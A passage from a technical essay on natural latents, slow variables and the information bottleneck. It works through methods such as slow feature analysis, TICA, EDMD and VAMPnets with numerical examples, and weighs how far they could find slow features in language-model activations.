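The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, which no person and language model do. Small errors in mediation and redundancy do only limited damage, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* that small disagreements about the predictions can break the guarantee. There are partial ways around this problem. In the same discussion, one of the two writes that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused." Wentworth and Lorell's immediate aim is a theory of agents, and they regard practical applications as a later step.

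Whether information is redundant also depends on which variables we observe. If two particles tend to be close together, the position of each gives information about the other's. We could instead describe the pair by their centre of mass and their separation, which can be independent, and the redundancy would then disappear. Wentworth replies that physical influences act locally, which makes it natural to divide the world by place and time. This seems right for a gas, and dividing a text into passages is similarly natural. Locality offers little help with a single activation vector, however, because its entries have no positions in space and a feature is often a direction that mixes many of them.

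The theorems also place no limit on how strangely a system encodes the information. For example, a one-way permutation is a scrambling that is easy to perform and reversible in principle, but practically impossible to undo. If a network's activations were passed through one, they would contain exactly as much information as before and satisfy the same theorems, but no probe could read them. Real networks are unlikely to do anything so extreme, but tracking requires that a simple map can recover the property, and mutual information doesn't depend on how complicated the map is. Wentworth agreed that this was a real gap and said that encoding had become the main focus of his work.

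Practical results also came slowly. Chan, Lang and Jenner quote Wentworth's 2022 report that attempts to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, "basically did not work." A local version of the method worked better in an image-generating network, but Wentworth had not written up either experiment.

### Conservation over a finite distance

The problem of the infinite limit is easier to fix. Wentworth agrees that the theory has to work at finite distances, and a small example shows what this involves. Suppose each message in a chain consists of three independent bits, each equally likely to start as 0 or 1. At each link, the first bit never changes, the second flips with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the third flips with a probability of 1 in 10. The table gives the number of bits of information that a later message contains about the original:

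| Links apart | Conserved bit | Slow bit | Fast bit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.531 | 2.530 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.008 | 1.997 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.920 | 0.000 | 1.920 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.561 | 0.000 | 1.561 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 1.013 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The Telephone Theorem describes only the bottom of the table, where the conserved bit is all that remains. It treats the slow and fast bits alike because both eventually disappear. But for predicting 100 links ahead, the slow bit is almost as useful as the conserved one, and the fast bit is useless. Exact conservation is rare in real text and images, so slow variables may be the only ones to find there.

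Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest looking for plateaus, stretches of the chain over which the information hardly falls. Here the total stays close to two bits between 10 and 100 links, after the fast bit has faded and before the slow bit has decayed much. The plateau again depends on timescale separation. If the slow bit flipped once in 50 links instead of once in 10,000, there would be no plateau and no obvious place to stop.

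The same example connects slow variables to natural latents. Let X₁ be the original message, X₂ a later one, and Λ the original values of the conserved and slow bits. When the messages are adjacent, Λ does not mediate between them, because their fast bits still share 0.531 bits of information. When they are 10,000 links apart, Λ is no longer redundant, because the later message reveals almost nothing about the original slow bit. Between 10 and 100 links, the mediation and redundancy errors are both below 0.1 bits. A slow variable is therefore approximately a natural latent over a limited range of distances, whose width depends on the gap between the slow and fast rates.

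To turn this into a method, we can write the slow bit as +1 or −1. Its expected value at the next link is 0.9998 times its present value, so after n links the factor is 0.9998ⁿ. If the bit were exactly conserved, the factor would be 1. The finite version of Wentworth's argument uses functions whose factor per link has an absolute value close to 1, instead of functions that agree perfectly. This factor gives the decay rate, which the theorem lacks.

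The size of the factor matters more than its sign. In the earlier example of whose turn it is in chess, the factor is −1. Wentworth's argument covers this case because the functions fₙ can differ from one link to the next, but a search for quantities that barely change would miss it.

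## Why a compressed predictor keeps slow variables

In *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems*, Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues (2023) proved that if a learner's memory is limited enough, it best predicts a system's future by keeping the system's slowest mode. This theorem is the best support for the claim that a good predictor represents slow variables, but it depends on several conditions, and a language model doesn't meet most of them.

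### The information bottleneck

Let X_t be the state of a system at time t, and H_t a compressed summary of it. An encoder is a rule that gives the probability p(h|x) of each summary h for each state x. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, is the problem of finding the encoder that minimises

I(H_t; X_t) − β I(H_t; X_{t+Δt})

when the goal is to predict the state a time Δt ahead. The first term is the cost, measured as the information that the summary contains about the present. The second is the benefit, the information it contains about the future. The number β sets the exchange rate, so at β = 3 one bit of prediction is worth three bits of memory.

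The summary depends on the future only through the present, so it can't contain more information about the future than about the present. If β is 1 or less, the penalty for storing information is therefore at least as large as the reward for prediction, and the best encoder stores nothing. This remains true as β rises above 1, until a critical value β₁, where the best encoder suddenly begins to depend on the state. More transitions follow at higher values of β.

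The bottleneck selects the variables, which the Mori–Zwanzig formalism doesn't do. Schmitt and colleagues show that any further processing of H_t can only lose information about the future, so an analyst can find the best summary first and work out its equation of motion afterwards.

### The theorem and why it holds

The transfer operator is the linear operator that carries a probability distribution over states forward in time. Its modes are the decaying patterns of the two-shaped molecule. If the system is now in state x, the probability of finding it in state y after a time Δt is

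p(y|x) = φ₀(y) + e^(λ₁Δt) ψ₁(x) φ₁(y) + e^(λ₂Δt) ψ₂(x) φ₂(y) + …

Here φ₀ is the equilibrium distribution. Each λ is the negative of one of the earlier decay rates μ, so the slowest mode has the λ closest to zero. Each ψ is a function of the current state that determines how much of the matching pattern φ is present. For the molecule, ψ₁ is nearly constant within each of the two shapes and has opposite signs in them, so its value identifies the shape.

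The theorem assumes that the system is Markov (its future depends only on its present state), that it has settled into a steady state, and that its slowest mode is separated from the others by a gap. For β just above β₁, the best encoder is then approximately

p(h|x) = p(h) exp[β e^(λ₁Δt) ψ₁(x) f₁(h)] / N(x)

where f₁(h) is a number attached to each summary and N(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The state enters only through ψ₁(x), so the summary is a noisy reading of the slowest mode. At equilibrium, when the steady state has no net flows, no other mode contributes at this transition. Away from equilibrium, a little of the second mode can mix in, with a relative weight of roughly e^(−(λ₁−λ₂)Δt). This correction shrinks as the gap or the lag time grows.

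The proof starts from the encoder that stores nothing and asks which small change would first improve it. Suppose the summary begins to depend on mode n with a small strength a. The information it gains about the present is proportional to a². After a time Δt, the mode's correlation with its starting value has shrunk to e^(λₙΔt). For weak signals, information is proportional to the square of the correlation, so the information about the future is smaller by a factor of e^(2λₙΔt). The objective therefore changes by an amount proportional to

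a² (1 − β e^(2λₙΔt))

This is positive when β is small, so storing the mode is worse than leaving it out. It turns negative once β exceeds e^(−2λₙΔt), and that threshold is lowest for the slowest mode. At equilibrium the modes don't interact, so each can be considered separately.

Schmitt and colleagues checked this on a particle moving randomly in a potential with two wells, for which they could compute the best encoder numerically. The first transition came at β ≈ 1.1, after which the encoder depended on ψ₁ alone. At β ≈ 1.8 the encoder began to depend on ψ₂ as well. The theorem covers only the first transition, so the evidence that later modes enter in order is numerical.

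The summary is almost pure noise just above a transition, because the encoder has only begun to depend on the state. To get a usable variable, Schmitt and colleagues take the most probable summary for each state.

The squared factor also sets how fast a system's present loses its value for prediction. At long lag times,

I(X_t; X_{t+Δt}) ≈ C e^(2λ₁Δt)

where C is a constant, so information decays at twice the rate of the slowest mode. For the slow bit in the earlier chain of messages, the correlation after 10,000 links is 0.135 and its square is 0.018. For a single bit C is about 0.72, which gives the 0.013 bits in the earlier table.

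### How much is worth keeping

A second example from Schmitt and colleagues shows when a predictor should store more than one slow variable. A particle moves in a landscape with two large wells, each divided into two small ones by a lower barrier. The encoder can use only a fixed number of symbols to describe the particle's position. The researchers made β very large, so the number of symbols was the only limit on memory. The theorem requires strong compression, so it doesn't cover this example, but the setup is more like a neural network of fixed size trained to predict as well as it can.

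When the noise is weak, the particle rarely crosses even the low barriers. Two symbols capture about one bit of information about the future, and four capture about two bits, enough to identify which small well the particle is in. Further symbols add almost nothing. When the noise is strong, the particle hops so often between neighbouring small wells that its starting position within a large well soon stops mattering. Two symbols still capture about one bit, which identifies the large well, and this is now nearly all the information available about the future.

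The eigenvalues of the transfer operator show the same difference. Under weak noise, four of them are close to 1, one for each small well. Under strong noise, only two are close to 1, and a gap separates them from the rest. Whether the particle's current small well counts as a slow variable therefore depends on how often the particle hops between small wells over the prediction horizon.

A summary that predicts well can still be awkward to use. When Schmitt and colleagues described a particle in a double well with two symbols, the symbols had memory, meaning that the next symbol depended on earlier symbols as well as the current one. A particle that was on the left one step ago and is now on the right is probably near the boundary and likely to go back. Using four symbols made the memory worse because it added more boundaries.

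The summary can also be hard to read. Another of their systems is a driven wave whose state moves over the surface of a doughnut. Two numbers were enough to store nearly all the information about its future, but only because the encoder cut the surface open and flattened it, so the numbers jump whenever the state crosses the cut. With four numbers, the motion followed simple linear equations. Both descriptions satisfy the bottleneck equally well, so even a proof that a network stores the slowest mode wouldn't show that a linear probe could find it.

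A compressed predictor can learn variables that people can interpret. Schmitt and colleagues trained a neural network on an approximate version of the bottleneck, using videos of ten colonies of cyanobacteria whose internal clocks made them brighten and dim. They had not been told how the colonies differed. The network summarised each colony's state in two numbers, which moved in wide loops for some colonies and narrow loops for others. The width of the loop measured how well the bacteria's clocks were synchronised. The experimenters then revealed that they had grown the colonies with different amounts of a chemical that affects the clock, and the split between wide and narrow loops matched this difference. This is good evidence that compression helps, but the training explicitly penalised the network for retaining information about the past, and language-model training does not.

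### Slow and predictable are different

Three random sequences illustrate which information the bottleneck preserves. In each, the next value is ρ times the present value plus fresh Gaussian noise, scaled to keep the sequence's variance at 1. Values n steps apart have correlation ρⁿ and mutual information −½ log₂(1 − ρ²ⁿ) bits.

| Correlation per step, ρ | Bits about the next step | Bits about ten steps ahead | Mean squared change per step | β needed to store it at a lag of one step |
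|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 1.23 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.0000007 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| −0.99 | 2.83 | 1.23 | 3.98 | 1.02 |

The first two rows show why slow variables are worth keeping. The first sequence gives about 14 times as much information as the second one step ahead, and well over a million times as much ten steps ahead. At β = 3, an encoder given all three sequences would use about 3.3 bits of memory on the first and none on the second.

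It would also use 3.3 bits for the third sequence, which changes sign at almost every step. The mean squared change of this sequence is 3.98, close to the maximum of 4 for its variance. But it alternates so regularly that it is exactly as predictable as the slow one. The formula contains only even powers of ρ, so the sign of ρ makes no difference.

Creutzig and Sprekeler (2008), in *Predictive Coding and the Slowness Principle*, had already worked out how the two properties are related. They compared the bottleneck at a lag of one step with slow feature analysis, which finds the combinations of inputs that change least from one step to the next. Each combination must have a variance of 1 and be uncorrelated with the others, to rule out trivial answers. Both methods find the same combinations when the encoders are linear and the signals are Gaussian with the same statistics forwards and backwards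 in time.

Slow feature analysis and the bottleneck may rank the same combinations differently. Slow feature analysis gives a combination with correlation ρ a score of 2(1 − ρ), the bottleneck gives it 1 − ρ², and both rank the lowest score first. The two orders agree if every ρ is positive. But a combination with ρ = −0.99 comes first or nearly first under the bottleneck and last or nearly last under slow feature analysis. The methods also divide a limited capacity differently. Slow feature analysis gives every component the same amplitude, while the bottleneck gives more predictable components larger amplitudes.

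Creutzig and Sprekeler note that this kind of disagreement arises only when time comes in discrete steps. Text comes in discrete steps, so the exception applies to variables such as whose turn it is in the record of a chess game.

In continuous time, a variable can persist while it changes if it oscillates. When water flows past a post, it sheds vortices from alternate sides in a steady rhythm. The leading modes of this flow have complex λ, whose real part gives the decay rate and whose imaginary part gives the oscillation frequency. Schmitt and colleagues trained a bottleneck network on a simulated flow of this kind, and its two-number summary traced a near-circle at the right frequency. The spatial patterns it learned matched the modes the researchers calculated separately by a standard method. The theorem ranks modes by the real part alone, so its "slowest" modes are the ones that decay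 most slowly, and "most persistent" would be a less misleading term.

### Whether the conditions hold for a language model

The Markov condition fails if the state is just the current token, because earlier tokens also help predict the next one. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured how well four open models predict web text with increasing amounts of context. The predictions kept improving up to about 10,000 characters, which implies that characters that far apart depend on each other directly.

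Adding past measurements to the state often restores the Markov property. For the Lorenz system, a simple model of chaotic convection with three coordinates, Schmitt and colleagues found that about six successive values of one coordinate could replace all three. The equivalent for text is to define the state as the whole document so far. But each state then contains a complete copy of the previous one, so every fact about the past, including the exact wording of the first sentence, becomes a conserved quantity. The theorem would then give no basis for choosing the topic over the third letter of the title.

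A better approach is to compress the past and predict only what is new. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes this past–future version of the bottleneck, which has an exact solution for linear Gaussian systems. But the solution no longer has to correspond to modes. According to *Dynamics Aware Past-Future Information Bottleneck* (2026), no linear system with an internal state can produce the optimal compressed map from past to future. Forcing the map into that form discards some of the predictive information.

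The spectral gap is also doubtful. In a Markov chain with finitely many states, the information between distant symbols either decays exponentially, at a rate set by the second-largest eigenvalue, or levels off at a constant. *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (2023) quotes a theorem that rules out a power law. Yet Scheibner and colleagues found that in web text, the information between two characters falls steeply over the first five to ten characters and then roughly as d^(−0.12), where d is the distance between them. With that exponent, a hundredfold increase in distance reduces the information by only about 42%. In Wikipedia articles the decay seems to steepen beyond about 1,000 characters.

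A power law is a sum of exponentials with decay rates arbitrarily close to zero, so it suggests a continuous range of timescales with no natural cutoff between slow and fast modes. The steep initial fall may separate spelling from everything slower, but it wouldn't separate topic from tone or plot.

A fixed hidden variable that a model identifies more precisely as it reads, like the θ of the earlier de Finetti argument, could explain the long tail only if text had less than half a bit of uncertainty per character once the variable was known. Scheibner and colleagues draw this conclusion from the fact that the improvement shows no sign of levelling off. A mix of topics alone is very unlikely to make text that predictable.

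The steady-state condition fits somewhat better. A model has less context at the start of a document than at the end, so its activations don't have the same statistics throughout. Text also, in a sense, never settles into a single steady state, since a document in French rarely turns into one in English. The theory can handle this second problem. Schmitt and colleagues show that when a system has separate regions with no movement between them, the best encoder first stores which region the system is in. By this reasoning, a document's language should be among the first things a compressed predictor keeps.

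Strong compression is the condition that large models violate most clearly. Standard next-token training rewards good predictions and does not penalize memory use, so it resembles a bottleneck with a very large β and a fixed size. That size is large, since even the small Gemma model described earlier has 2,304 numbers in its main vector. Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025) explain in *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* that, as capacity grows, the best summary of Gaussian signals starts with one component and adds others one at a time, each at its own threshold. A model with room for thousands of components could have passed the thresholds for many fast variables as well as the slow ones. This fits the finding from persistent sparse autoencoders that most features are fast.

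The short lag further weakens the preference for slow variables. At a lag of one step, the sequence with ρ = 0.5 becomes worth storing at β = 4. At a lag of ten steps, that threshold rises to more than a million, while the threshold for the slow sequence is only 1.22. Likewise, grammar is much more useful for predicting the next token than for predicting a word on the next page.

*Predictive information in a sensory population* (2013) points out that when motion is both Gaussian and Markov, predicting the next position and velocity is equivalent to predicting the entire future. This holds because the target is the complete next state. A language model's target is a single token, which reveals little about the state of the text. Attention partly makes up for this by letting later positions read the activations at earlier ones, so in training, prediction errors at later positions also shape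 what the model stores at earlier ones. How much this lengthens the effective lag is unclear.

Models also seem to learn variables in the opposite order from the bottleneck, which adds the most persistent variables first as β rises. When Scheibner and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because β doesn't measure training time. The result suggests that long-range information improves prediction only slightly at each token and that a model takes a long time to learn to use it, so slow features may be weak or missing in a briefly trained network.

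## Computing slow variables from data

An analyst can estimate a system's slow variables without knowing its equations, using pairs of measurements taken a fixed lag time apart. Chemists, fluid dynamicists and neuroscientists developed methods for this largely independently. Klus, Nüske and colleagues (2017) showed in *Data-driven model reduction and transfer operator approximation* that several of these methods are the same calculation applied to different sets of functions. For a language model, the measurements are activations and the lag time is a number of tokens.

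### Slow feature analysis

Slow feature analysis looks for a function g whose output, y(t) = g(x(t)), changes as little as possible from one step to the next. Here x(t) is the vector of measurements at time t. The quantity to minimise is the mean squared change,

Δ(y) = ⟨(y(t + 1) − y(t))²⟩

where the brackets denote an average over time. To rule out constants and repeats, each output must have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation with the others. The algorithm that Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002) published in *Slow feature analysis* always finds the best functions within a chosen family.

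For linear functions, the calculation has two steps. The first, whitening, rotates and rescales the measurements until every direction has variance 1 and different directions are uncorrelated. The second finds the direction in which the changes between successive whitened measurements vary least.

*Slow Feature Analysis* (Escalante-B. and Wiskott, 2012), a review of applications, points out that g must compute its output from a single moment's measurement, so it can't produce a slow output by taking a moving average. The method therefore has to find a property that is present in each measurement and also persists. Applied to a network, it works like a probe that needs no labels.

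The same review describes a test in which a simple rule produced each number in a sequence from the previous one, while a hidden parameter slowly changed the rule. The numbers varied chaotically. Slow feature analysis, using windows of ten successive numbers and polynomials up to third order, produced an output whose correlation with the hidden parameter was 0.96. A document's topic is roughly this kind of hidden parameter, because it changes which words are likely without being a word itself.

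However, the slowest output may not be the hidden cause. *How slow is slow?* (2009) reports that the method can detect signals slower than the force that drives the system. This is possible because some nonlinear functions of a signal vary more slowly than the signal itself. For example, squaring the sum of two tones produces a component at the difference between their frequencies, which can be far lower than either frequency.

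Nonlinear functions also require a lot of computation. The usual approach computes many products of the measurements and then applies the linear method to the enlarged vector. The linear method takes little computation on the 2,304 numbers in Gemma's main vector, but adding every square and pairwise product gives about 2.7 million functions, and their covariance matrix would have seven trillion entries. Escalante-B. and Wiskott suggest splitting high-dimensional data into blocks, extracting slow features from each, and combining them in later layers, although this no longer guarantees the best answer.

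### Time-lagged independent component analysis

Time-lagged independent component analysis (TICA) works at any lag time τ. After subtracting the mean of each measurement, the analyst computes two matrices. C(0) contains the covariances between measurements at the same moment, ⟨xᵢ(t) xⱼ(t)⟩, and C(τ) contains the lagged covariances, ⟨xᵢ(t) xⱼ(t + τ)⟩. TICA then solves

C(τ)w = λC(0)w

Each solution w defines a combination of measurements, y = w·x, and λ is the correlation between y now and y a time τ later. If y is a single decaying mode, its timescale is −τ/ln λ.

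Suppose two instruments record mixtures of a slow signal s and a fast signal f:

x₁ = s + 3f

x₂ = s − 3f

The signals are independent and have variance 1. Their correlations from one step to the next are 0.95 for s and 0.1 for f. The matrices are then

C(0) = [10, −8; −8, 10] and C(1) = [1.85, 0.05; 0.05, 1.85]

where a semicolon separates the rows. For w = (1, 1), C(0)w is 2w and C(1)w is 1.9w, so λ = 1.9/2 = 0.95. For w = (1, −1), the two factors are 18 and 1.8, so λ = 0.1.

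| Combination | Signal it contains | Share of total variance | λ at a lag of one step | Timescale in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | s | 10% | 0.95 | 19.5 |
| x₁ − x₂ | f | 90% | 0.1 | 0.4 |

TICA ranks s first, whereas principal component analysis (PCA), which orders directions by variance and ignores time, ranks f first. Many analysts start by reducing their data with PCA, and keeping only the first component here would discard s. Looking at the instruments separately wouldn't reveal s either, because x₁ and x₂ each have a lag-one correlation of only 0.185. Similarly, a network can have a slow direction even if none of its neurons looks slow on its own.

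TICA is closely related to slow feature analysis. Since Δ = 2(1 − λ), as in the earlier comparison with the bottleneck, minimising the change is the same as maximising the correlation at a lag of one step. In matrix form, linear slow feature analysis solves

½[C(1) + C(1)ᵀ]w = λC(0)w

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. This is TICA at a lag of one step, provided that C(1) is symmetric. It is symmetric if the data have the same statistics forwards and backwards in time, as in the example, where Δ is 0.1 for s and 1.8 for f. Seabrook and Wiskott (2024), in *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, extend slow feature analysis to longer lags in the same way. TICA users often average the lagged matrix with its transpose too, which makes the two methods identical.

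### The Koopman operator

The Koopman operator is the linear operator that carries functions of the state forward in time. It turns a function g into the average value that g will have a time τ later:

(Kg)(x) = E[g(x(t + τ)) | x(t) = x]

The operator K is linear even if the system's dynamics are not, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A mode of the operator satisfies Kψ = λψ, so its expected value is multiplied by λ in each lag time. The functions ψ₁ and ψ₂ in the earlier expansion of the transfer operator are such modes. The drawback is that K acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions.

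*A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator* (Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley, 2014) reduced the problem to ordinary regression. Its method, extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD), starts with a list of functions called a dictionary. The analyst evaluates every function at both moments of each pair and fits the matrix that best predicts the later values from the earlier ones. The eigenvalues of this matrix estimate λ, and its eigenvectors show how to combine the dictionary functions into modes.

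A small nonlinear system shows how this works. At each step, x becomes 0.9x and y becomes 0.5y + x². If the dictionary is x, y and x², the next values are 0.9x, 0.5y + x² and 0.81x², all of which are linear in the dictionary. EDMD recovers the modes exactly:

- x, with λ = 0.9
- x², with λ = 0.81
- y − 3.23x² (rounded), with λ = 0.5

Without x² in the dictionary, EDMD still returns two modes, but the second eigenvalue now depends on the sampling. The estimate is about 0.81 if the samples come from late in the system's trajectories, where y is close to 3.23x², and 0.5 if x and y are independent and symmetric about zero. *Generalizing Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2021) makes the general point that EDMD returns as many modes as the dictionary has functions, even if the true operator has fewer modes in their span, so a larger dictionary isn't necessarily better in this respect.

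*Beyond Invariant Dictionary* (2026) explains that, as the sample grows, the fitted matrix approaches the true operator followed by a projection back onto the dictionary. More data therefore can't make up for a poor dictionary. The Mori–Zwanzig formalism uses the same kind of projection, but the fitted matrix leaves out the memory and noise terms that made the earlier equation exact.

If the dictionary contains only the raw measurements, EDMD is equivalent to TICA. If each dictionary function instead equals 1 inside one region of the state space and 0 elsewhere, EDMD gives a Markov state model, a table of the probabilities of moving between regions.

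A rich dictionary can also make one slow variable look like many. Klus and colleagues applied EDMD to a randomly jittering particle on a spring, using polynomials of its position. The eigenvalues were 1.00, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.049, which are nearly successive powers of 0.37. The first belongs to the constant function, and the others to polynomials of increasing degree in the particle's position. If s in the worked example is a Gaussian signal of this type, polynomials of s have eigenvalues 0.95, 0.95², 0.95³ and so on, and forty-four of these polynomials are slower than f. An analyst can therefore learn little about the number of slow variables by counting slow modes.

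### VAMPnets and the variational principle

The choice of functions would be easier with a score that measured how close a candidate came to the true slow mode. For reversible systems, whose statistics are the same in both directions of time, such a score exists. Any function with mean 0 and variance 1 can be written as a sum of modes, g = c₁ψ₁ + c₂ψ₂ + …, where the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Its correlation with itself after a lag τ is then

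c₁²λ₁ + c₂²λ₂ + …

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the largest one, and it equals the largest only if g is the slowest mode. So an analyst who doesn't know the true mode can compare two candidates and prefer the one with the higher correlation. The same argument works for several functions at once, using the sum of their correlations.

Mardt, Pasquali and colleagues (2017), in *VAMPnets for deep learning of molecular kinetics*, trained neural networks on a more general score that does not require reversibility. The variational approach for Markov processes (VAMP) is used to find functions of the present that correlate as strongly as possible with functions of the future. The VAMP-2 score is the sum of the squares of these correlations. In the worked example, a network with a single output scores 0.9025 if it finds s and 0.01 if it finds f.

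Squaring connects VAMPnets to the information bottleneck, where the predictive value of a weak signal was also proportional to its squared correlation. It also removes the sign, so the alternating sequence with ρ = −0.99, which slow feature analysis ranks last, scores about 0.98 out of 1. VAMP can therefore find a variable that alternates, such as whose turn it is in a chess game.

A network trained only to predict its own future output could achieve zero error by outputting 1 for every state. Mardt and colleagues prevent this by subtracting the mean from each output and rescaling it to a variance of 1, as slow feature analysis does.

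They first tested the method on a 50,000-step simulation of a particle in two unequal wells. The network had five outputs that added up to 1, so each could act as the probability of being in one state. The learned states gave the most detail around the barrier, where a small change in position most affects which well the particle ends up in. The resulting slow mode agreed with a direct calculation that divided the line into 200 intervals. In *Extended dynamic mode decomposition with dictionary learning* (2017), a neural network similarly learns the dictionary for EDMD, while the algorithm estimates the operator.

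### Finding conserved quantities

A conserved quantity is a mode whose eigenvalue is exactly 1 at every lag, so the methods above can discover conservation laws, at least in simple cases. One such case is a weight on a frictionless spring, with position x and velocity v in units that make the point (x, v) move around a circle at a steady rate. No linear combination of x and v is conserved, so TICA finds no conserved quantity. EDMD with the dictionary x², xv and v² returns x² + v², the energy up to a constant factor, with λ = 1. With a larger dictionary, it would also return other functions of the energy, such as its square, so the analyst has to work out which results are independent.

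Excluding constants is harder here because the energy is itself constant within any one recording, so subtracting that recording's mean leaves nothing. The analyst needs recordings with different energies and must subtract the mean over all of them together. A conserved quantity then varies between recordings but not within them. Similarly, in text, the language of a document is usually constant throughout, so subtracting each document's average activation would erase it along with every other fixed property.

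An example from Klus and colleagues shows how a conserved quantity becomes a slow one. A fluid circulates in two neighbouring vortices, and a particle in one never crosses to the other. The particle's vortex is therefore a conserved quantity, with λ = 1. When random jitter lets particles cross occasionally, λ falls slightly below 1. With 100,000 simulated points and a dictionary of 1,250 functions, EDMD clearly separated the two vortices.

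Experimenters can even create exact conservation artificially. Escalante-B. and Wiskott describe an experiment on images of handwritten digits, which have no time order. The experimenters paired random images of the same digit and treated each pair as two successive moments, so the digit never changed within a pair. A simple classifier using the nine slowest outputs misclassified 1.5% of images, compared with 0.95% for a network designed for the task. "Slow" here only means shared by both members of a pair, so the choice of pairs determines the result. If an analyst pairs passages from the same document, the author's formatting habits count as slow, just as the topic does.

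### Diffusion maps for data without time order

If the measurements have no time order and the analyst has no labels with which to pair them, the remaining option is to infer the dynamics from the shape of the data. Gökdemir and Rydzewski describe the main method, called diffusion maps. It first assigns a similarity to each pair of samples,

G(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/ε²)

where ε sets how close two samples must be to count as neighbours. The analyst then corrects for the fact that some regions contain more samples than others, and rescales each row of similarities to add up to 1. The rows now give the probabilities of an imaginary random walk that hops between nearby samples. The walk's slow modes serve as the estimated slow variables.

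This works for molecules under an assumption about their physics. At equilibrium, a molecule is rarely in a high-energy configuration, so sparse regions of the data mark the energy barriers. If the molecule is subject to friction and random kicks of equal strength in every direction, the energy landscape also determines the relative speeds of its motions. With the appropriate density correction, the imaginary walk then has the same slow modes as the real molecule.

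The worked example shows what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose the signals are Gaussian. The direction containing f has a variance of 18, and the direction containing s has a variance of 2. Under random kicks of equal strength, relaxation time is proportional to variance, so diffusion maps would rank f as nine times slower than s, when it is actually much faster. Gökdemir and Rydzewski mention a refinement that measures distance relative to the local spread of the data, but the analyst still has to estimate that spread. There is no evidence that a network's activations move like a molecule kicked equally in every direction. Texts also come in order, so there is little reason to discard that order.

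### Choosing the lag and collecting enough data

All the time-based methods need a lag τ, and a short lag usually makes slow variables look faster than they are. The standard check is to compute the implied timescale, −τ/ln|λ(τ)|, at several lags. It is constant for a true mode, but for an imperfect one it starts too low and rises towards the true value as the lag grows.

Suppose a measured variable gets half its variance from the slow signal s and the other half from noise that is fresh at every step. Its correlation after n steps is 0.5 × 0.95ⁿ, and the true timescale is 19.5 steps:

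| Lag in steps | Correlation | Implied timescale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.299 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 0.038 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 17.2 |

A longer lag gives a better estimate in principle, but the correlation soon becomes too small to measure. With 10,000 independent pairs, the sampling error is about 0.01, more than three times the correlation at a lag of 100 steps. Researchers usually compromise by choosing the shortest lag beyond which the implied timescales level off.

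Klus and colleagues used a Markov state model to analyse simulations of a ten-amino-acid peptide, totalling three microseconds. The model's timescales levelled off at a lag time of about four nanoseconds, and only one process was slower than this lag. They grouped the model's 50 states into two with a clustering algorithm called PCCA+ and found that the slow process was the chain folding into a helix.

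A further check, the Chapman–Kolmogorov test, raises the matrix estimated at one lag to the nth power and compares it with a matrix estimated directly at n times that lag. Researchers can't use the variational score to choose the lag, because correlations fall as the lag grows. *GraphVAMPNet, using graph neural networks and variational approach to markov processes* (2022) therefore describes the score as a way to compare models at the same lag.

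For text, the implied timescales may never level off. When a correlation decays as a power law in distance, its implied timescale keeps growing with the lag, and the long-range information in web text seems to decay roughly this way. Schmitt and colleagues name climate, ecosystems and disordered materials as other systems whose overlapping timescales cause problems for methods based on timescale separation.

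High-dimensional data can also produce strong correlations by accident. Suppose an analyst collects one pair of 2,304-dimensional activations from each of 23,040 documents, and the activations in each pair are unrelated. A standard result on random matrices implies that the best pair of linear functions would still have a correlation of about 0.6 in this sample. VAMPnets guard against this by computing the score on a held-out tenth of the data, and an analysis of activations would need the same precaution.

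Long recordings don't fully solve the problem, because the accuracy of an estimated rate depends on how many times the event occurs. If a molecule flips four times in a simulation, the estimated rate has an uncertainty of about 50%, however many snapshots the simulation contains. Chemists can speed up the flips by pushing the molecule along a good collective variable, but they need to observe flips to find that variable. Gökdemir and Rydzewski call this the "chicken-and-egg" problem. Some researchers start with a rough variable and improve it after each simulation. The problem is milder for language models, since researchers can usually feed them as many suitable documents as they need.

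With too few recordings and very flexible functions, slow feature analysis tends to find an output that depends only on the time elapsed in the recording. The slowest possible output is half a cycle of a cosine, which starts high and ends low whatever the recording contains. For a recording of 1,000 steps, its Δ is about 0.00001, ten thousand times smaller than the Δ of s. A transformer's activations often contain information about a token's position in the document, so an analyst could find an output of this shape even with linear functions and plenty of data.

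### Irreversible dynamics

Text read backwards has different statistics from text read forwards, so methods that assume reversibility may be unreliable for it. A system is reversible if, at equilibrium, it moves from state A to state B as often as from B to A. Its eigenvalues are then real, so we can rank its modes and give each a timescale. Irreversible systems can have complex eigenvalues.

Suppose a quiz transcript cycles through three kinds of line: a question, an answer and a comment. At each step it moves to the next kind with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays on the same kind. The transition matrix's two eigenvalues other than 1 are −0.35 ± 0.78i. Their magnitude is 0.85, so the position in the cycle is fairly persistent. But slow feature analysis averages the lagged matrix with its transpose, which removes the imaginary part and leaves −0.35. At a lag of three steps, when the transcript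 has usually gone once around the cycle, the same procedure gives +0.60, and no single timescale fits both numbers. Seabrook and Wiskott show that averaging a system with its time reversal at each lag doesn't generally describe a single consistent reversible system.

VAMP avoids the averaging, but it measures something different from persistence. Let a be a sequence of fresh random numbers, and let the state at time t contain the current number and the previous one. Nothing in this system lasts longer than one step. Yet the current number predicts the next state's "previous number" perfectly. At a lag of one step, the three linear methods give three different answers:

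| Method | Highest value | What produces it |
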